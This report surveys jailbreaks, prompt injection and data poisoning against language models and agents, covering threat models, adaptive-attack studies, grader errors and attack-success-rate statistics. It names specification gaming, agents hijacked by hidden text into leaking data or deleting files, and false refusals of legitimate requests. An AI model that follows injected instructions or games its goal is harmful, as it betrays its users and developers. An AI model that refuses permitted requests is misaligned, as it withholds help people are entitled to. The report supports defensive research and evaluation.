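# Defending AI systems against jailbreaks and other exploits: research directions, measures of progress and public funding

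## What jailbreaks and other exploits are

An exploit of an AI system is any deliberate manipulation that makes the system behave against the intent of its developer or its user. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, an input by which a user gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and an AI system that processes the material acts on them against its own user. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data that gives the finished model a hidden flaw or trigger. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies these exploits, started with simpler targets such as spam filters and now also has to deal with systems that write code, search inboxes and act for their users with little supervision.

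### One stream of text

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, continues a text one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word. The model computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

A chat application builds a conversation on top of this. The company that runs it usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see, and puts it at the start of the sequence. The user's first message follows, then the reply, then the next message. Markers called role tags show where each part of the text came from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the tags also indicate rank, so a system prompt outranks a user's message, and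 the model should treat text from a tool as information rather than instructions. Developers train their models to respect an order of this kind. In a March 2026 account of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI calls its version the Chain of Command. It assigns an authority level to each instruction, whether from OpenAI, developers who build on its models or users, to help settle conflicts.

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent system as at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. The model and the software work in a loop. The model produces text that the software treats as a command, for example to open a web page. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the sequence,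 and the model continues from there. Text from a stranger's web page therefore ends up in the same sequence as the system prompt and the user's request.

Nothing in the model's design forces it to treat that page only as information. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. The role tags are a learned pattern, which the model can misapply. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers on models' internal states to detect which role a piece of text registered as, and found that wording often outweighed the tag. Text that reads like a user's request tends to register as one even when it is tagged as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate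 rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) compares the flaw to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. David C agrees on the cause but calls the comparison dangerous, because SQL injection has a cure. Database engineers can use parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never runs user input as a command. A developer who took the comparison too literally would look for a similar fix for language models, which have none and may never get one.

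### Who attacks, who is harmed, and when

In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who gets a released AI system to do something its developer meant to prevent, through the same text box that everyone else uses. The harm usually falls on other people, because the attacker typically wants material that is dangerous to the public. In a harmless case, a pupil might persuade a school's AI homework tutor to write a whole essay when it is meant to give only hints.

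A prompt injection also happens after release, but the attacker does not need access to the system. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has put hidden text in a CV instructing the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The recruiter is both the user and the victim. A prompt injection can do more harm when the model is an agent, because the hidden text can trigger actions such as forwarding private emails, deleting files or writing to third parties. NIST calls this agent hijacking.

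Researchers define these terms differently. Vassilev and colleagues call the recruiter's case "indirect" prompt injection and use "direct" prompt injection for users' own attempts to override a system prompt. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as a prompt injection if the user's message imitates a higher-ranking source. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack a jailbreak if it defeats the model designer's intent and a prompt injection if it defeats the user's. That usage is the easiest to apply, and it makes clear who the victim is.

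Data poisoning happens during training, although the damage shows up later. The attacker adds or alters some of the training data. In a textbook example from Vassilev and colleagues, someone poisons an image classifier so that it returns a label of the attacker's choice for any picture containing a small square of white pixels. The classifier still labels pictures without the square correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss the flaw. The attack first harms the developer, whose model doesn't behave as intended, and may then harm anyone who relies on the model.

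Vassilev and colleagues fit these cases into a larger scheme, the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its six authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and the American and British governments' AI institutes, and the guidance is voluntary. They classify an attack by the type of system, the stage at which it occurs, the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities and the attacker's knowledge. For generative AI they list four goals:

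- making the system unavailable to others
- making it produce wrong or attacker-chosen output
- extracting private information, including the system prompt or the training data
- getting round restrictions on use, a goal they add specifically for generative models

Each exploit above requires a different capability. A jailbreaker needs only query access, the ability to send the model messages. Someone who injects prompts needs to control a resource that the model will take in, and a poisoner needs to control some training data. An attacker who controls the model itself can retrain it until it stops refusing. The categories overlap, since a poisoner can plant a trigger phrase that later works as a jailbreak for anyone who knows it.

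### Threat models and levels of access

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. The homework tutor has to withstand bored teenagers who spend an evening trying to break it. A model with advanced knowledge of biology may have to withstand a funded group that can work on it for months, and a defence good enough for the tutor could be useless against that group.

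Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- **Full access to the parameters.** The parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. An attacker who has them can observe the model's internal states and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output.
- **Access to output probabilities.** The attacker can send any input and see the model's score for each possible next token, which can reveal that a failed attempt came close.
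- **Access to outputs only.** The attacker sees the finished text and nothing more. An ordinary chatbot customer is in this position.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, has full access to it. Vassilev and colleagues note that some attacks developed on open-weight models also work on closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a provider's interface.

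Attackers' access to a system, knowledge of its defences and computing resources can vary independently. Of two people using the same chat window, one who has studied the defence and adapts the attack to it is in a much stronger position. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers large computing resources to test whether a defence holds at all, rather than how much effort it takes to break.

Threat models in research on image classifiers typically let the attacker change each pixel only by a small fixed amount, so researchers could compare defences under the same limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on language models almost always lets the attacker type anything, and sometimes lets the attacker retrain the model. This is more realistic, but it leaves researchers without agreed limits on the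 attacker when they measure a defence.

### Kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any technical measure, inside the model or around it, that stops or limits misuse. NIST's notice on agents sorts controls into those on the model, those on the surrounding system and those that involve human oversight. Most methods in use fit into these categories.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to rank its sources of instruction. Data filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of the training material, while unlearning tries to remove it afterwards. Formatting techniques mark untrusted text so that the model is less likely to act on it. Classifiers check inputs, outputs or the model's internal states, and the system blocks what they flag. Account monitoring lets a provider notice repeated attempts and ban the people behind them. Limits on tools and data reduce what a hijacked agent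 can do. Approval steps require a person to approve any consequential action before the agent takes it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed plan review and configurable tool permissions among its own measures in its reply to NIST's notice.

Developers often combine several defences so that an attack must get past all of them, a practice called defence in depth. These defences are not always independent. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a detector built on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

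### Errors, misaligned models and two hard cases

Plenty of bad behaviour by AI systems involves no exploit. Suppose an assistant summarises a contract and leaves out a penalty clause. This is an error if the model missed the clause, but a prompt injection if the other party hid text in the contract telling the model to omit it, even though the summary is the same. Because of this distinction, Vassilev and colleagues leave plain inaccuracy out of their taxonomy. An error rate of one in a thousand may be tolerable when errors are random, but an attacker will look for an input that causes the error and use it every time.

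A model may also do damage while pursuing a goal that nobody intended. NIST's notice lists this as a risk from "uncompromised" models, separate from adversarial attacks and planted backdoors. One of its examples is specification gaming, in which a model meets its goal as literally stated but defeats the goal's purpose. This is not an exploit either, because no outsider has manipulated anything. Some of the same precautions still help. For example, an agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, whether an attacker has manipulated it or it is pursuing an unintended goal.

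Cases are harder to classify when an innocent person behaves like an attacker. Suppose a gardener asks a chatbot how to kill a wasps' nest beside a playground, gets a refusal, then rewords the question and gets sensible advice. The gardener deliberately got around a refusal, but this is not a jailbreak, because the developer never meant to block advice about wasps. The first response was a false refusal, meaning the blocking of a legitimate request. Getting an answer counts as a jailbreak only if the developer intended to withhold it. If a developer reserves certain information for licensed professionals, and a user gets it by falsely claiming a licence, that is an exploit.

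Tests often fail to make this distinction. Rando and colleagues note that many automated graders count any response other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless. Such a grader would score the gardener's second message as a jailbreak. They also describe trivial "attacks" in which the user supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, which reveals no meaningful new weakness. Both problems stem from the lack of a formal definition of "harmful". Human judges don't fully solve this, since few people could say whether bomb-making instructions would work.

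A security researcher can run into the same trouble through ordinary work. She might paste a suspicious email into a model and ask what its hidden text is for, or ask for help finding flaws in software her company makes. If the developer means to allow such work, she has exploited nothing. But her request may match a criminal's word for word, and then a safeguard based only on the text will either refuse her or let the criminal through. Red-teaming, the authorised attempt to break a system in order to find its weaknesses, differs from this work because it produces real jailbreaks and injections. The safeguard has still failed in those cases, although permission changes what happens to the jailbreaks and injections afterwards.

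### Who defends, and why outsiders need a measure

Developers do much of the defending, since they train the models and run the systems around them. Academics design defences and break one another's. *The Attacker Moves Second* had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and Northeastern University, including one affiliated with MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers. Other nonprofits test models or publish guidance. For example, the security foundation OWASP puts prompt injection first on its list of risks for applications built on language models.

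Governments also have their own testers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, worked with the UK AI Security Institute, several leading developers and the security company Gray Swan on a public competition to hijack AI agents. According to Gray Swan's figures in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

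It is currently hard for a customer or a ministry reading that result to find out whether next year's models are any better. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no such proofs, so people can judge a defence only by testing it, and researchers test under such different assumptions that their results are routinely impossible to compare. Developers of closed models also patch them as new attacks appear, often without announcing it. This protects users, but Rando and colleagues note that an outsider may not know which version a published result describes.

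Defenders' own figures can also be misleading. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Perfection is also not a realistic standard. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will bring it out. They still see value in testing and repair, because these can make attacks harder than most would-be attackers are able or willing to attempt. To know whether a defence has done that, people outside the company need a way to measure how hard the system is to break, and to repeat the measurement when the system changes.

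## Why defences must be tested against attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker studies a particular defence and changes the attack to defeat it. In a static test, the tester runs a fixed list of attacks whatever the defence does. The low figures that Nasr and colleagues overturned came mostly from static tests, or from general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence. A developer could report such figures honestly and still mislead customers, because the figures only measure how well the defence copes with old attacks.

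### What a fixed list leaves out

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adaptive attack as one built after the developer has completely specified the defence. The attacker can use knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker can design a new attack against the changed version.

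Real attackers choose their method after a defence is in place and can watch how it responds. A fixed list of attacks contains only methods that somebody has already found, usually against a different system. If few attacks on the list succeed, this shows that the defence stops those methods, but not that it would stop new ones.

Many people who want to jailbreak a chatbot will copy a jailbreak from a forum and give up when it fails. A static test measures their chances of success fairly well until someone posts a new one. But a skilled minority adapts by finding new methods, which everyone else can then copy.

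Testing a defence on a fixed list of attacks is also less informative when developers have built the defence around similar attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that in most of machine learning, a model fitted too closely to familiar cases is still partly useful. Such a model is much less useful in security, because attackers look for unfamiliar cases.

An attacker also needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, as Athalye and colleagues put it. A static test can therefore reveal that a defence is weak if old attacks get through, but their failure is little evidence that the defence is strong.

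Security engineers have long assumed that the enemy is well informed. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy steals the system. In the modern version of his rule, only the key has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". The assumption is sensible for AI products too, because researchers publish papers about their defences and any customer can probe a chatbot.

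### How defences for image classifiers fell

Researchers first learned this lesson with image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the classifier mislabels it. After several failed attempts to make classifiers label such pictures correctly, some groups tried to detect and reject them instead.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten of these detection methods, and all ten failed against an attacker who targeted them specifically. They considered an attacker who did not know the detector existed, one who knew how its developers had trained it but could not see the finished detector, and one who knew everything about it. Two detectors caught at least 98% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of them. An attacker who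 knew about them got past both every time by distorting the pictures only about 10% more.

A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven disrupted the gradients that automated attacks follow, which hid the classifiers' mistakes from standard attacks without correcting them. Using attacks that worked around this disruption, the researchers defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. They could not refute the claims made for the other two defences, which both trained the classifier on altered pictures. One of those still labelled 47% of pictures correctly under attack. So a defence can at least partly survive an adaptive test when its developer has tested it properly and claimed no more than the results support.

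Developers responded by running adaptive tests of their own. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no new defences had such a test in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked 13 recent defences from three top conferences and got past every one, although almost all had come with an adaptive test.

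The developers had described their tests as adaptive, but often they had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to change it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. They offered their evidence to all the developers before publishing, and everyone who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

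### Twelve defences for language models

Research on language models largely went back to static tests. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues judged that language model defences were being tested less well than image defences had been a decade earlier. The 12 defences they chose covered four approaches: adding protective instructions to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering inputs or outputs, and running a check that is supposed to be hidden from the attacker. They later presented the work at USENIX Security 2026, a major computer security conference.

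They used four families of attacker, which all follow the same cycle of trying an input, observing the result, keeping what came closest and revising it:

- **Gradient-based attackers** use the model's parameters to work out which changes to the text would help. The researchers found this unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement-learning attackers** are language models that train on a score for each attempt, so they improve with practice.
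- **Search-based attackers** keep a pool of promising attempts and have a language model rewrite them over many generations.
- **Human attackers** took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attack methods they thought most likely to work, rather than trying them all. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers sometimes raised their score without achieving anything.

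The defences did much worse against the search attacker than originally claimed. Two prompt-based defences had let through as few as 1% of the static attacks in a standard set of agent tasks, but the search attacker succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% to 96%. The attacker got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

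Knowing the design of MELON, one of the hidden-check defences, helped the search attacker beat it more often. The attacker succeeded 76% of the time without being told that MELON was there, and 95% of the time once it had the details.

A static test can also miss weaknesses in a model that has no added defence. Tested without such a defence, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack, but the search attacker succeeded in 75% of cases.

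On 29 scenarios that both people and software attempted, the human participants together succeeded in all 29, the search attacker succeeded in 69% with up to 800 tries per scenario, and the static attack never worked. This comparison favours the humans because it combines the results of many people but counts only a single run of the program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attacker.

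Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because they followed each developer's own test procedure, and the tasks, underlying models and definitions of success differ between defences. Their conclusion is about the quality of testing and does not extend to every possible defence. They left out agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted material, because attacks on such agents would be bound to fail in most of their scenarios. These designs suit only a limited range of tasks. GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than the other models, and with some defences added, the search attacker succeeded against it only about half the time. The researchers believe a bigger budget would overcome it, but they did not test this.

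### Separating adaptation from extra effort

The attackers in these tests usually had more computing power and more attempts than those in the original tests, which could partly explain their higher success rates. Two other studies help to separate the effect of these extra resources from the effect of adapting to the defence.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on two agents built from small language models. The agents had tools for jobs such as making payments, and an attack counted as a success if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. On one agent, ordinary injections worked 9% of the time with no defence and less often with a defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence on both agents.

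Two of the eight defences were designed specifically to stop machine-generated attack text. For these, the researchers compared text optimised against an undefended agent with text optimised against the defence itself. The attack success rate against one defence rose from 24% to 76% on the first agent and from 22% to 61% on the second. Against the other defence, it rose from 53% to 79% and from 8% to 54%. Attacks tuned to a particular defence also generally worked better against it than attacks tuned to other defences.

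These results come from only 100 test cases and from models that were small and dated even in 2025. Zhan and colleagues also gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defence, and did not combine defences. The effect may well differ in size in a commercial product.

More recent evidence comes from *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark accepted at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. One language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker can see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies, while the defender sees only the current round. A person could do much the same by opening a new chat after every refusal. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles across 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 contests.

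If the researchers counted only the first round, attackers succeeded against the three defenders in 0%, 0% and 1% of contests. After 15 rounds the figures were 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

An attacker with 15 attempts will do better than an attacker with one, even if it learns nothing from them. The researchers therefore gave all attackers 15 attempts in three scenarios, but let only some of them see their earlier attempts. Those attackers won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none. The sample is small, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is the clearest evidence here that learning from the defender helps attackers beyond the benefit of extra attempts.

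Jain and colleagues also saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and ran them again. These inputs worked 67% of the time against the model that the attacker had originally beaten, but only 12% of the time against the other two. Static tests usually reuse attacks that somebody found against another system, so a model can do well on them simply because the attacks weren't made for it.

Letting the defender see earlier rounds also helped. In a separate experiment, it reduced the attackers' success rate from 57% of contests to 31%.

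### Attackers that are themselves AI

It is no longer safe to assume that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Tramèr and colleagues insisted in 2020 that they couldn't be, because each defence needed its own careful analysis. In *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues had an AI agent attack defences for image classifiers without human help. The agent broke 75% of those written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had devised attack methods that beat every existing method in its comparison, and proposed this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defence.

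AI attackers do not yet replace human testers. Jain and colleagues note that a language model may refuse to carry out an attack, so people can try strategies that the model would refuse.

### Realism, expense and partial protection

These tests can look unfair because few real attackers have unlimited computing power and a copy of the design. Athalye and colleagues argue against artificially limiting computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to beat is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a defence that can be beaten in a day by a cluster of ordinary graphics chips. This reasoning is less convincing for a product like the school's homework tutor, where needing a day on a cluster would deter every likely attacker.

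Many of the attacks needed fairly few tries. Among the searches that succeeded against agents, Nasr and colleagues report a median of between 13 and 110 tries before the first success, depending on the model and the defence. The information available to the attackers is a better reason to doubt that the results apply to real attacks. The search attacker received the filters' confidence scores, which a commercial provider could keep hidden. The human competitors were not told that a defence might be present and still got past every defence tested, but they could watch the agent's reasoning as it worked, which someone who hides text in a web page usually can't do.

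Strong tests are also expensive, because they need skilled people or a lot of computing. Testers can save money by starting with an attacker who knows nothing about the defence, as Carlini and Wagner did. Six of the ten detectors they tested did much worse against this attacker than their developers believed, and a defence that fails at this stage needs no further testing. Nasr and colleagues advise academics to spend some time attacking their own defence by hand, because they know its weak points best, and then to make it easy for outsiders to try. Using only one automated attacker saves money but can miss many successful attacks. In the ICML benchmark, three attacker models together found about twice as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though with three times as many contests.

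A defence can still be useful after it has been broken. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they defeated may still have merit, and Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. But even partial protection can make a system less useful. When Nasr and colleagues added the most resistant filter to an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%.

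An adaptive test can measure partial protection as well as failure. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's instructions telling it to trust the main task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, attackers' success rate fell from 41% to 26%. The rate fell to zero in two scenarios involving false claims of authority, but did not change in one where the model had to keep a password secret. Developers can use such results to decide where the paragraph is worth adding.

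### The warning of another lost decade

Rando and colleagues warned in February 2025 that another ten years of work might produce no meaningful progress. They pointed to the defence of image classifiers, which was still largely unsolved after a decade even though attackers could change each picture only within a fixed limit. They argued that the problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

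The cause is not a shortage of research. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of several of the studies above, kept a list of papers on adversarial machine learning that reached 13,697 entries. A continuation of the list at Waseda University, which is sorted automatically, added 2,806 more between September 2025 and September 2026.

Eight months after the warning, Nasr and colleagues reported finding the old mistakes in new defences. Their results support the warning, as does Gray Swan's public competition, in which attackers beat every model.

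Other results since then are more encouraging. Agents that fix their plan in advance can rule out some attacks by design, although Rando and colleagues saw little hope of building defences on firm principles. Measurement has also improved, at least for agents, because researchers can check whether an agent used the wrong tool or revealed a password without having to decide what counts as "harmful". If AI agents keep getting better at finding attacks, developers will be able to run serious tests more often, although criminals will be able to use such agents too.

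Rando and colleagues also accepted that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they saw hardly any improvement in the worst case, which is what a determined attacker looks for. The ICML benchmark shows that average and worst-case results can differ widely. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate of successful attacks of the three models, but in a larger follow-up on the password scenario it revealed the secret in 30 of 60 contests, compared with only 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model overall. Success rates in the main test were also still rising at round 15, the limit the researchers had set to reduce computing costs.

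## Counting successful attacks

The attack success rate is the usual measure of how easily a system breaks, and most of the percentages in the tests above are attack success rates. Researchers calculate it in several ways, so the same results can produce a low or a high figure.

### Attempts, goals and repeated tries

Suppose a tester picks 50 goals, each a harmful request that a model should refuse, and makes ten attempts at each. Of the 500 replies, 20 give the forbidden help, and together they cover eight of the goals. The success rate per attempt is 20 out of 500, or 4%. The success rate per goal within ten attempts is 8 out of 50, or 16%.

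Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the second version as a formula. For n goals and at most k attempts at each:

*success rate within k attempts = (number of goals with at least one success in k attempts) ÷ n*

Some studies count other units. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), for example, divides the number of jailbroken conversations by the number of all conversations.

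The success rate per goal rises with the number of attempts, even if the model and the attack stay the same. If each attempt has an independent chance p of working, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 2% chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once about 87% of the time. Gray Swan's finding that every model fell to at least one of 272,000 attacks is a result of this type with a very large k, and it doesn't measure how often a single attack works.

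Researchers sometimes compare success rates that come from different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a well-known paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack had 392 tries at each request, while the older one had a single try. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

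They also sent Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, a set of harmful requests 50 times each without any jailbreak. The grader counted at least one reply as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% with the same requests and model. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but anyone who proposes a new attack should at least show that it beats repeating the original request.

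### Why real attempts are not independent

The figure of 87% assumes that every attempt at every goal has the same 2% chance of succeeding. If instead attempts had a 4% chance on half the goals and no chance on the other half, the average would still be 2%. After 100 attempts at each goal, the attacker would have achieved about 98% of the vulnerable goals and none of the others, or about 49% overall.

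Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured how the chance of success varied across 159 harmful requests for three attacks on two models. They fitted a curve to describe this variation. Under their model, the share of requests for which every attempt has failed falls as a power of the number of attempts, much more slowly than the exponential fall expected if every request had the same chance of success. From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumed that a request would never succeed if 100 attempts had failed, was wrong by 12 points on average.

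The spread also affects which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack did worse than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other.

Feng and colleagues still assume that repeated attempts at the same request are independent, which real attempts often aren't. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance next time, as Jain and colleagues found. A provider that notices the failures may ban the account, which cuts the chance to zero. The temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, also matters. If the operator sets it to zero, the model gives much the same reply each time, so 100 identical requests amount to little more than one.

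### What zero successes can show

If a tester makes n attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 straight failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. A tester who always used this rule would set the limit too low in at most about one test in 20.

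A limit of 3% is not very reassuring. A system with a true attack success rate of 2% would pass such a test 13% of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts would probably succeed against it at least once. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

Nguyen and colleagues put 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 once each. Their strictest grader found no successes, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 6%. When they asked each question 100 times, half of the 50 requests produced at least one reply that the same grader counted as harmful. From their own informal reading of the replies, they put the figure at about 42%.

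Small counts above zero need similar care. For one successful attack in 50 attempts, the textbook margin of error gives a range of about −2% to 6%, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval, which statisticians prefer for small counts, runs from 0.4% to 10.5%. For a second system with four successful attacks in 50, it runs from about 3% to 19%. These Wilson intervals overlap so much that the test gives little evidence that the first system is safer.

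These calculations apply only to attempts like the ones in the test. If 3,000 attacks from a fixed list fail, the tester can put a low upper limit on the success rate of attacks from that list, but not on that of new attacks by an adaptive attacker. Repeating one request also provides less evidence than spreading the same number of attempts over many requests. For the attackers in the ICML benchmark who won none of their 36 contests, the rule gives an upper limit of about 8%, but the real uncertainty is greater because the contests covered only three scenarios.

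### Who decides that an attack worked

Early studies used keyword matching, which counts a reply as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase. Nguyen and colleagues show that this can greatly overcount successes. They tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96% under keyword matching, the highest of eight attacks. When a language model graded the replies on how specific and convincing they were, the rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. The researchers read 50 replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

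Most researchers now use a language model to grade replies, because expert judges are slow and expensive. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated graders with human labels on two sets of replies. On the first set, the three best graders agreed with people 88% to 92% of the time. The second set left out refusals, so it contained more doubtful cases. On this set, the grader from JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark, was 85.5% accurate, but human judges considered 35% of the replies it counted as successes to be failures. Its accuracy was high mainly because most of the attacks had failed.

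*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. Of 6,642 replies that an automated grader had flagged as harmful, human labelers judged only 1,437 to be harmful. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other automated graders did only slightly better than chance. Averaging several graders barely helped, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

Both studies tested the grader from HarmBench, another 2024 benchmark. It agreed with people 88% of the time on Mu's first set, but only 45% of the time on one group of replies in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Much of the difference probably comes from how the replies were selected. Obvious refusals are easy to grade, so including them makes any grader look good. Selection can't explain the whole difference, because the better graders also did well on Mu's second set. The models and attacks also differed, and some attacks produce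 garbled text that graders misread.

Grading errors can also make equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that attackers beat half the time, and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. If the grader correctly labels 90% of successful attacks on one system but also counts 30% of failed attacks as successes, the measured success rate will be 60%. If it misses more successes on the other system but miscounts fewer failures, the measured rate could be 46%. They advise researchers to publish the grader's error rates separately for each system and attack.

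Grading errors are a bigger problem when an attack makes repeated attempts. Suppose a grader wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes. If an attacker makes 100 attempts and all of them fail, the grader will still report at least one success 63% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this pattern in an attack that relies on very large numbers of attempts. In one comparison, that attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false positives. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

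Human graders are a better but imperfect standard. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model had tried to comply, so they could mark a reply as harmful even if its instructions would never work.

### Compliance and usable help

StrongREJECT, a grading method from 2024, was an early attempt to distinguish replies that give real help from those that only agree to help. A refusal scores zero. Any other reply is marked from 1 to 5 on how specific it is and again on how convincing it is, and the method rescales the average of the two marks to run from 0 to 1. A reply with a 4 and a 3 scores 0.625. An incorrect reply can still score well if it is specific and convincing.

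Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, checked whether jailbroken models answer correctly without having to test dangerous instructions, such as a bomb recipe. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics, then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%. All eight jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals in mathematics, but the tax was as high as 92%.

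If jailbreaks generally made models less capable, many would yield poor instructions, which would help defenders. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic on five Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They used 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers, and five sets of multiple-choice questions, largely in biology. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

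The jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, but by only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when it had the most time to reason. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the question in a code, and weaker models often failed to decode it. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%. On a separate set of 25 harmful biology requests, the same attack got past Anthropic's classifiers at least 92% of the time on each of the three models they protect.

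The two studies differ in their attacks as well as their models. Zhu and colleagues note that the heaviest losses in the earlier work came from attacks that use a second language model to rewrite the question, which can change its meaning. None of their own 28 jailbreaks does this. So some attacks probably still cause heavy losses, but an attacker can choose one that doesn't.

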